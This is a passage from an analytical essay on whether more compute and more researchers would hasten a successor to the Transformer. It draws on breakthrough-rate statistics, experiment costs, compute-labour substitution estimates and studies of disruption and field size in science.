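In this example, 100 teams working in separate directions finish two years before 1,000 teams sharing 50 directions. Adding another 1,000 teams to the same 50 directions saves no time, but spreading the original 1,000 over 100 directions saves two years. We need evidence to know how much AI researchers share directions, but the example explains why headcount alone isn't enough to judge how fast a field is searching.

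Returns to effort diminish in this example even when no two teams duplicate each other's work. Going from 10 teams to 100 cuts the wait by a factor of 5.5, as if λ were 0.74, but going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of only 1.8, as if λ were 0.26. A λ estimated when a field was small could therefore be much too high once the field has grown. Extra effort cannot bring the wait below two years unless it also speeds up the steps that have to happen in order.

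The two years and the 200 team-years are invented, and the true figures for a successor could be very different. A single experiment can be quick, as the original Transformer trained within days. But researchers usually need to run several experiments one after another, and a convincing test against today's best models would require a much larger run.

### Three dates in fourteen years

If more effort raises the hazard rate, AI breakthroughs should have become more frequent since 2012. The usual list is AlexNet (2012), the Transformer (2017) and large language models (2020). That is three in the 14 years to 2026, or one every 4.7 years on average.

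Three events in 14 years are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant rate, their number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of three is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an expected count between 0.6 and 8.8. That corresponds to an average gap of between 1.6 and 23 years. The highest rate in that range is 14 times the lowest, so even a tenfold difference in the rate could go unnoticed.

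The list is also open to dispute. Counting from 2012 guarantees at least one event, because AlexNet is the reason for starting there. The language models of 2020 mostly scaled up earlier ones, so they may not belong on a list of new ideas. A broader list might add AlphaGo in 2016 and the first reasoning models in 2024.

| Events counted | Number in 14 years | Average gap, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
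| AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models | 3 | 1.6 to 23 years |
| The same list without AlexNet | 2 | 1.9 to 58 years |
| The Transformer only | 1 | 2.5 to about 550 years |
| The three usual events, AlphaGo and reasoning models | 5 | 1.2 to 8.6 years |

Comparing the years after 2012 with those before doesn't help much. Even if the 14 years before AlexNet contained no breakthrough, a constant rate over all 28 years would have put all three events in the second half by chance one time in eight. If there had been one earlier breakthrough, at least three of the four would have fallen in the second half about 31% of the time. People also tend to remember the ideas that led to today's systems, which makes earlier decades look emptier than they seemed to researchers at the time.

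We therefore can't tell from the dates whether breakthroughs have sped up or kept the same pace. But the dates do rule out the most optimistic possibility, that the hazard rate rises in proportion to spending on computing. OpenAI's spending has doubled more than twelve times since 2017. If the rate had risen as fast, even starting from one breakthrough a century, the field would have had more than 40 by now. OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the whole field's, but no plausible correction for that would reduce 40 to the one or two breakthroughs on most lists.

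## Does more experimental compute make a new architecture easier to find?

Breakthroughs have not increased as fast as spending on computing. One possible reason is that developing AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017 took very little computing power. The hardware and training times in the table come from the papers that introduced them, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

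| Network | Hardware | Training time | Rough time on one H100 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 Nvidia GTX 580 cards | 5 to 6 days | under half an hour |
| Transformer, basic version | 8 Nvidia P100 chips | 12 hours | about an hour |
| Transformer, larger version | 8 Nvidia P100 chips | 3.5 days | 6 to 7 hours |

The last column compares the chips' maximum speeds, so real runs would take somewhat longer. Retraining the larger Transformer would cost less than $20 at $2 to $3 an hour for an H100. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed at the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. It could in theory train the larger Transformer about 19 million times in three and a half days.

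Each of these figures is for a single training run. The Transformer paper credits one of its authors with evaluating "countless model variants", and nobody has published the total. But even a thousand runs of the larger Transformer would cost only about $20,000 today.

Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were too small for convincing demonstrations. He said computers have since grown so much that proving an idea may not take much more computing power. He recalled that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. He thought a company needs the most compute when it wants to build the best system and its rivals are all using the same approach.

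Sutskever's argument implies that when researchers have too little compute to test their ideas, adding more can bring a discovery forward by many years, as faster graphics cards did for neural networks. Once they have enough, extra compute saves little time unless they also have more ideas to test.

### How large does a test have to be?

Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it as it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas and less compute than its rivals could tell the next Transformer from an idea that would fail when scaled up. Sutskever replied that his company had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else. He has a stake in that answer, since his company has raised far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic.

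The cost of a convincing test of a new architecture depends on how small the test can be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which implies a cost of around $400 million. The table shows how many ideas a laboratory could test for $1 billion, depending on each test's size relative to such a run.

| Size of test | Cost of each test | Ideas tested for $1 billion |
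|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of the full run | $400,000 | 2,500 |
| One hundredth | $4 million | 250 |
| One tenth | $40 million | 25 |
| Full size | $400 million | 2 |

If a test at one thousandth of full size is reliable, a well-funded laboratory will run out of good ideas before it runs out of compute. But if researchers don't trust an idea until it works at a tenth of full size, compute seriously limits how many ideas the field can try, and ten times as much compute would let it try ten times as many.

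Laboratories can test in rounds. They could try 100 ideas at the smallest size for $40 million, the best ten at the next size for another $40 million, and the best two at a tenth of full size for $80 million. This would total $160 million, compared with $4 billion for testing all 100 at a tenth of full size.

Screening ideas in small tests fails if an idea's advantage appears only at scale. Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as the Transformer in the smallest test, but this ratio falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in size. The new architecture would need 1.4 times as much compute at one hundredth of full size, about the same at one tenth, and only 0.7 times as much at full size. The laboratory would have dropped it in the first round, even though it would be the better architecture at full size.

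Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best at one size was not always the best at another. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

Two Chinese companies reported more recent, conflicting evidence in October 2025. Earlier that year, MiniMax had released a model in which most layers replaced ordinary attention with a substitute that needs less compute, but it went back to ordinary attention for its next model, M2. It said that small versions of the mixed design had matched ordinary attention on standard tests, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi Linear* that its own mixed design beat ordinary attention in a model with 48 billion parameters. Both companies were trying to improve the current approach, so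 neither case tests a successor. MiniMax's experience also suggests that the choice of test matters as much as the size of the model, because the standard tests did not measure the multi-step reasoning at which the mixed design was worse.

A new architecture also has to beat the Transformer, which thousands of people have spent years tuning. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many published improvements to the Transformer in one shared codebase. Most made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly small changes or ones their inventors had developed in that same codebase. If the benefits of even modest changes depend so much on the surrounding software and settings, a completely different architecture could easily lose its first comparison with the Transformer for reasons unrelated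 to its merits.

With 50 runs per idea instead of one, a researcher can tune a new design's settings before judging it, rather than guess them. Fewer good ideas then fail because of poor settings, so extra compute can bring a successor sooner even if the number of ideas stays the same.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories already use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from figures the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute. Because OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled that figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year cost roughly $500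 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for two Chinese developers after those companies went public.

| Company | Yearly compute spending on research and development | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
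| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. All these figures are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

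About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, but possibly very little of that work was a search for new paradigms. It includes small runs that test whether a planned training run will work, comparisons of different mixtures of training text, models that generate artificial text to train other models, and complete models that the company never released. A laboratory that only wanted to train a better Transformer would still need all of these. Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research". But even 1% of the $4.5 billion spent outside the final runs would have paid for more than 100 tests of new architectures at $400,000 each.

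Sutskever also told Patel that small companies are less outmatched than they look, because their rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. The first reason is now hard to defend for Anthropic. The company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to near-final projections that Epoch AI used. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic thus spent more on research compute in six months than Safe Superintelligence is known to have raised in total. The second reason is more convincing, because a small company can put all its compute into one unusual idea, while a large one has to divide its compute among text, images, video, coding and new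 products.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The formulas for waiting times treated research effort, E, as a single quantity. In fact it combines people's work, L, with experimental compute, K, and the value of extra compute depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

E = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

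The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one replaces the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so a small team can keep raising its output by adding compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. If σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

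Suppose γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so E is also 1. Compute then rises while the number of researchers stays the same. The last column applies the result to a discovery that would have taken 30 years without the rise, assuming λ is 0.75 and effort stays constant afterward.

| Case | Rise in compute | Research effort | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 10-fold | 4.3 | 10 years |
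| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 100-fold | 30 | 2.3 years |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 10-fold | 1.8 | 19 years |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 100-fold | 1.98 | 18 years |

When researchers and chips are complements, research effort in this example cannot exceed 2 however many chips the field buys, because it has too few researchers to think of experiments to run on them. Effort is similarly limited if the field hires more researchers without buying more chips. If both inputs rise tenfold, effort rises tenfold whatever the value of σ.

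Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix.

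In their first version, K is simply the amount of research compute. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a test at one thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

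The same history supports both results because the price of compute relative to pay fell in one version and rose in the other. The first version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply. The companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace people. The second version uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose because those models grew so quickly. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

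Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions in the paper. The data on raw compute are better, but if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. They also had to guess many of the inputs. They applied their only figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff counts include salespeople, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

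The first estimate is also less stable than the paper suggests. Calculating the price of compute in a different way lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The paper describes that result as qualitatively similar, but a shortage of either input would eventually limit progress if σ were 0.89 and not if it were 2.58.

Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments, data and running their own models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not include this possible bottleneck in its model.

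The second version implies that more compute may not make a successor easier to find, even if the estimate itself is unreliable. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about three times its budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If its research compute and its largest training runs both triple, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each convincing test would also need three times as much compute. A better way of predicting large results from small tests would help more, because it would raise x without any new chips.

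The early stages of a discovery probably depend less on near-frontier experiments. A researcher with a new way of learning can first show that it works at all, as the inventors of the Transformer did on translation, before trying it on the largest models. Compute and researchers could therefore be good substitutes while people are looking for the idea, and complements once the field is deciding whether to accept it.

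### The hardware lottery

So far, compute has meant calculations that any architecture could use equally well. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, disputed that assumption in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker argued that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. One of Hooker's examples is neural networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips were made for video games, and it was mostly luck that they suited neural networks so well.

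AI chips are fastest at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a Transformer does. An architecture that works through many small steps in order, or activates only a few scattered units at a time, leaves most of the chip idle. Networks that imitate the brain's electrical spikes have this problem on ordinary chips.

Software can have the same effect. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard described how capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran poorly because programmers had optimised the standard software for more familiar operations. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues found that popular machine-learning software could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to a different type of chip, and that some of those that still worked became extremely slow.

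The history of Mamba, an alternative to attention that carries forward a running summary of the text, is evidence for both sides. Its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, wrote their own low-level code to make it fast on Nvidia chips. For the second version, in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), they simplified part of the design so that more of the work became matrix multiplication, and its central operation ran two to eight times faster. The chips influenced the architecture, much as Hooker would expect, but two researchers made it fast without a new chip. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) and found that a mixture of Mamba and attention beat a pure Transformer on all 12 of their standard tests. Pure Mamba was still worse than the Transformer at tasks such as copying from its input.

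Hooker's argument still seems to apply, although the variety of chips has grown since 2020. The largest data centres now use Google's and Amazon's own designs as well as Nvidia's, but all of these chips specialise in the same kind of multiplication because the companies want to run today's models cheaply. Automated programming could make unusual architectures easier to run, though companies have reason to use it on their current models first. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%.

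Buying more of the same chips can make a new architecture easier to discover without making it cheaper to adopt. Suppose a new architecture needs only a third as many calculations as a Transformer, but today's chips run it at a tenth of the speed. A test that takes one day with a Transformer then takes 3.3 days with the new architecture. With ten times as many chips, that test could finish in eight hours, so the inventors could try many more versions. But a company planning a $400 million Transformer training run would still have to pay about $1.3 billion to get the same result from the new architecture. It would have little reason to switch until someone wrote faster software for the new architecture or built a chip suited to it.

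## Do large research fields produce fewer fundamentally new ideas?

More computing power makes new ideas easier to test, but someone still has to think of them and other researchers have to adopt them. Studies of science as a whole suggest that both steps may get harder as a field grows. People often conflate three claims: that large fields produce fewer new ideas per researcher, that they produce fewer in total, and that they are slower to recognise the new ideas they do produce.

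In the Jones formula, the first of these claims means that λ is below 1, and the second that it is below zero. Only the second would make the next idea come later as the field grows. Slow recognition can also cancel the gain from finding an idea sooner. If a larger field has the idea after five years instead of ten, but takes eight years instead of two to accept it, the total wait rises from 12 years to 13.

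### Why a new paper struggles in a crowded field

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a large number of new papers can make it harder for any of them to displace the old ones. They suggest that reviewers and readers who have too much to read judge each new paper by its relation to famous papers they already know, and that authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper and avoiding ideas they can't present that way.

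The other mechanism would operate even if everyone read with an open mind. A new idea normally spreads gradually, as people find it in the references of papers they are already reading. When new ideas arrive too fast, they divide readers' attention, and none gets enough to change the field. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. When the grains fall slowly, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches run into each other and none gets far.

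They tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations to them, using a database that sorts papers into 241 subjects. The table shows how citations in one subject, electrical and electronic engineering, became more concentrated as the field grew.

| Papers published in the year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
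| about 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

In larger fields, the most-cited papers also held their places for longer. Chu and Evans compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers with their ranking a year later, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% a year. The AI Index counted 242,000 AI publications in 2023, more than in any of these examples, although the two counts define a field differently.

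A new paper in a large field was less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%, but the few that did got there quickly. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached it, the typical one took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. The study supports a version of the third claim in which researchers in a large field recognise a new idea almost at once or not at all.

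Chu and Evans acknowledge that the passage of time could also explain the pattern. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches until they find a good one, whose success then attracts more people. Settling on a set of central papers would then cause the field's growth rather than result from it. In their supplementary analysis, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself and adjusted for the calendar year. With these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without them, the figures above imply a rise of about 0.25, so a little over a third of the apparent effect of size remains after adjustment.

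One of their results does suggest that field size itself matters. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 0.1% when the field was ten times larger. The comparison follows the same people, so a new generation with different habits can't explain the increase.

A stable list of famous papers is also a poor sign of stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein, yet Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call that field stagnant. A 2021 blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, finds their theory very plausible but makes an exception for advances that an individual or a small laboratory can easily check, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, which both spread rapidly through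 large fields. Chu and Evans's theory is therefore more relevant to a successor to the current AI paradigm whose advantage appears only in very large training runs than to one that a small experiment could confirm.

### How the disruption index works

Citations to famous papers don't tell us whether new work is changing direction. For that, Chu and Evans used the disruption index, a measure of whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or together with them. Its formula is

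D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A successor to the Transformer should eventually score high, because researchers who adopted it would have less reason to cite papers on the Transformer.

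Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 five years after publication, which fits its reputation. But a Nobel-winning 1970 paper scores −0.55, even though it overturned a common belief that genetic information flows only from DNA to RNA, by showing that some viruses copy their genes from RNA into DNA. Later papers cited it alongside earlier work on the same viruses, so the index counts it as a continuation of that work. A new idea can therefore be fundamental and still score low on this index.

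*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) points out that a paper can also score well without anyone thinking it important. A paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it without citing its references, one cites both, and no other papers cite it or its references. For comparison, the patent on Google's original method for ranking web pages scores 0.16.

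Using another team's data, they also calculated the share of each country's 2010 papers that had a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. The ten countries with the highest shares averaged 1,836 papers each, and the ten with the lowest averaged 27,196. One explanation they suggest is that authors in small research systems replace widely known references with local ones. If so, the index could make small fields look more original for reasons largely unrelated to their ideas, which would weaken the part of Chu and Evans's evidence that relies on the index.

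### Has science become less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) made the best-known use of the index in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculating it for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 to 0.06 between 1980 and 2010. Titles also came to use a narrower range of words, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs like "improve" and "enhance".

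*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must both be zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Park and colleagues' data contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score. A fault in their plotting software left these out of the charts of the score distribution, but the averages still included them.

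In a similar public database, 97% of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references. Records with missing references made up a larger share of the older literature, which made early science look more disruptive than it was. When the researchers removed the perfect scores, the fall in disruptiveness almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

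Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) disagree in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. When they removed the papers without references from their critics' data, the average paper's disruptiveness still dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also said that a fifth of the records they could match in that data were not research. These included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and picture books about Curious George, which would not be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, which listed the references correctly for 45 and excluded the other three.

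*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. The critics' title now says only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, reports that they still think almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but that they do not claim science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, counts more than 100 other studies that found falling disruption.

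Many of those studies use the same index, so they may share its faults. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that scores fall simply because reference lists have grown longer. In the example with a score of 0.4, if two of the six authors who cited only the new paper had room for a longer list and added one of the new paper's references, F would fall to 4 and B would rise to 4. The score would drop to zero, although the new paper had not changed. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Petersen's re-analysis suggests disruption may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

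Measures that don't use citations give mixed results. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, includes Yang's (2025) study of six million patents. In that study, the citation index fell steadily, while a measure based on the patents' text rose and fell with the economy.

Average disruption has probably fallen modestly, rather than collapsing almost completely as the original charts showed. With an adjustment for missing references, Park and colleagues' own estimate of the fall for papers is 0.082. They compare this to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which makes it sound large. But it is less than a quarter of the 0.36 they first reported for the physical sciences, though the two calculations differ. The trend may not apply to AI, since Park and colleagues cite several studies in which disruption rose in young or fast-changing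 fields, including AI.

### A smaller share or a smaller number?

The number of papers has grown so much that even a large fall in the average would not show that science produces fewer new ideas. The numbers of disruptive papers in this table are Chu and Evans's estimated shares multiplied by the size of the field, so they can be compared with the shares.

| Papers in the field that year | Share with a positive score | Number | Share with a score in the top 5% overall | Number |
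|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number rises. When a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year, it produces about four times as many highly disruptive papers, as if λ were 0.6. When it grows from 10,000 to 100,000, it produces only 1.7 times as many, as if λ were 0.2. These values come from comparing different fields on a disputed index, and a count of papers is a crude measure of effort. But they support the claim that larger fields produce fewer new ideas per researcher and contradict the claim that they produce fewer in total. They are also in the same range as estimates from chess software and whole economies.

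Less encouragingly, Park and colleagues found that the number of papers with very high disruption scores stayed almost constant for decades while the total number of papers rose many times over. If that reflects the supply of new ideas, λ for science as a whole is close to zero, and adding researchers hardly makes the next one arrive sooner. They suggest that science may have a fixed "carrying capacity" for disruptive work. They also found that the fields producing this work kept changing, which suggests that its timing depends partly on when a field is ready for a breakthrough and where funders and scientists focus.

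The number of highly disruptive papers could also stay constant because of how the index works. A paper scores highly only if later papers stop citing its predecessors, and there may be a limit to how often a research community can abandon its old references. The index would then measure how often scientists change what they cite, rather than how often someone has an idea that warrants the change. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that highly disruptive papers have become less likely to attract many citations, which fits a failure to recognize new ideas better than a shortage of them.

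Park and colleagues also found that as the stock of earlier work in a field grew, its papers became more disruptive and its patents less so. They attribute the overall fall in disruptiveness partly to scientists using a narrower range of earlier work, by citing fewer different papers, older papers and more of their own.

### Small teams and large ones

A field can grow by adding teams or by enlarging the ones it has. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams tended to score higher, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Two of the breakthroughs behind today's AI came from fairly small teams, with three authors on the AlexNet paper and eight on the Transformer paper.

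Selection could explain much of this pattern. A project that extends a proven method is easier to plan and fund, so it can attract a large team, while someone with a strange idea may find only one or two people willing to help. The age of a field could also matter. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, a study of 1.5 million preprints, found that small teams of early-career researchers are typical of a field's early stages. Their work may be disruptive because the field is new, and might have been just as disruptive with more authors.

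Wu and colleagues tried to deal with this by following the same people as they moved between teams, and found that most of the effect remained. That rules out the possibility that original people simply prefer small teams, but the same person may still take a risky idea to two close colleagues and a routine one to a group of 20. Petersen and colleagues re-analysed the link and found it very small. If the effect is real, a field that put its new recruits into ever larger teams would gain less per recruit than one that formed more small teams.

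### What happens when a leading scientist dies

All these studies compare fields or teams that differ in many ways. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is closer to an experiment. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Each had worked in several small subfields, and the study matched these with similar subfields whose leading scientist lived, then compared how the two groups changed after the death. Since a scientist rarely dies because a subfield is about to change direction, a difference between the groups is probably a result of the death.

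After star scientists died, their collaborators published less in the affected subfields, but other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated in an earlier version of their paper that this increase averaged about 8.6%. Most of the scientists who published more came from outside the subfield rather than from among the star's rivals within it. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

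Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging someone so prominent discouraged outsiders. The stars do not seem to have kept them away by controlling money or journals. After a star died, though, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close colleagues could limit access to funding or publication, or if the subfield was tightly knit.

This is good evidence that an established group can delay new directions by discouraging people from trying them. It does not show that large fields delay them more, because Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields by whether they had lost a star scientist, not by size. They also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment means that a few large teams do most of the work. Research on the largest language models is more like particle physics than the small biology subfields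 they studied.

Their study is also about ordinary progress within an accepted framework. They note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a true paradigm shift, and that ignoring such a shift has serious consequences. A company that ignored a much better way of training models would soon fall behind, however eminent its chief scientist. The more serious risk for a successor to the current paradigm is that outsiders never start working on it.

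### The cost of changing topic

Outsiders may have good reason to hesitate. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had on average, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers whose work is going badly may be the most likely to change topic, so Hill and colleagues also looked at unexpected events that pushed people into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They found a penalty there too, which makes it more likely that the move itself lowers the impact of the work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) objects that an earlier version of the paper said too little about the benefits of changing topic. It also suggests that the timing of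 rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result.

Another study in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Yang (2025), followed 1.4 million scientists and found that papers were 39% more likely to be disruptive when their authors switched topics one standard deviation more than average. Switching has become rarer over time.

Both findings can be true if changing topic usually lowers a researcher's citations but occasionally leads to a breakthrough. Suppose that 100 papers by specialists each receive about 30 citations, while 100 papers by newcomers receive 10 each, except for one that founds a new field. The newcomers do worse on average, and most of them would have had better careers if they had not changed topic. But that one exception is enough to give the old field a successor. The penalty is therefore evidence that researchers have an incentive to stay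 with their topic, and it supports the claim of fewer new ideas per researcher only if it keeps people from changing. It might also reflect slow recognition, since newcomers have fewer colleagues who know their work.

### Keeping up with a larger community

Returns can diminish even if nobody resists new ideas and ideas never get harder to find. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, July 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the only obstacle is the time researchers spend learning what others have done.

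The model represents knowledge as a ladder, with each researcher on one rung. Researchers act at random moments, on average once per unit of time. In one version, everyone knows which rung everyone else is on. Any researcher on the highest occupied rung uses their turn to climb one rung, while anyone lower down uses it to catch up with the leaders.

Whenever someone reaches a new rung, that person is briefly alone there. In a community of N researchers, the chance that the next person to act is the leader is only 1/N. Otherwise, somebody catches up, and there are now two people who could make the next advance, then three, and so on. The chance that n actions pass without an advance is

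(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × ... × (1 − n/N)

This is the same calculation as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday. The answer grows with the square root of the number of possible birthdays, and here the number of actions between advances grows with the square root of N. Since the community performs N actions per unit of time, its speed is approximately

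speed = √(2N/π)

A hundred researchers climb about 8 rungs per unit of time, and 10,000 climb about 80. With 100 times as many people, the community advances only ten times as fast, as if λ were 0.5. Each person contributes a tenth as much, because only about 0.8% of actions in the larger community are advances, compared with 8% in the smaller one. Nunn and colleagues note that this could also explain the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, even if ideas are not getting harder to find.

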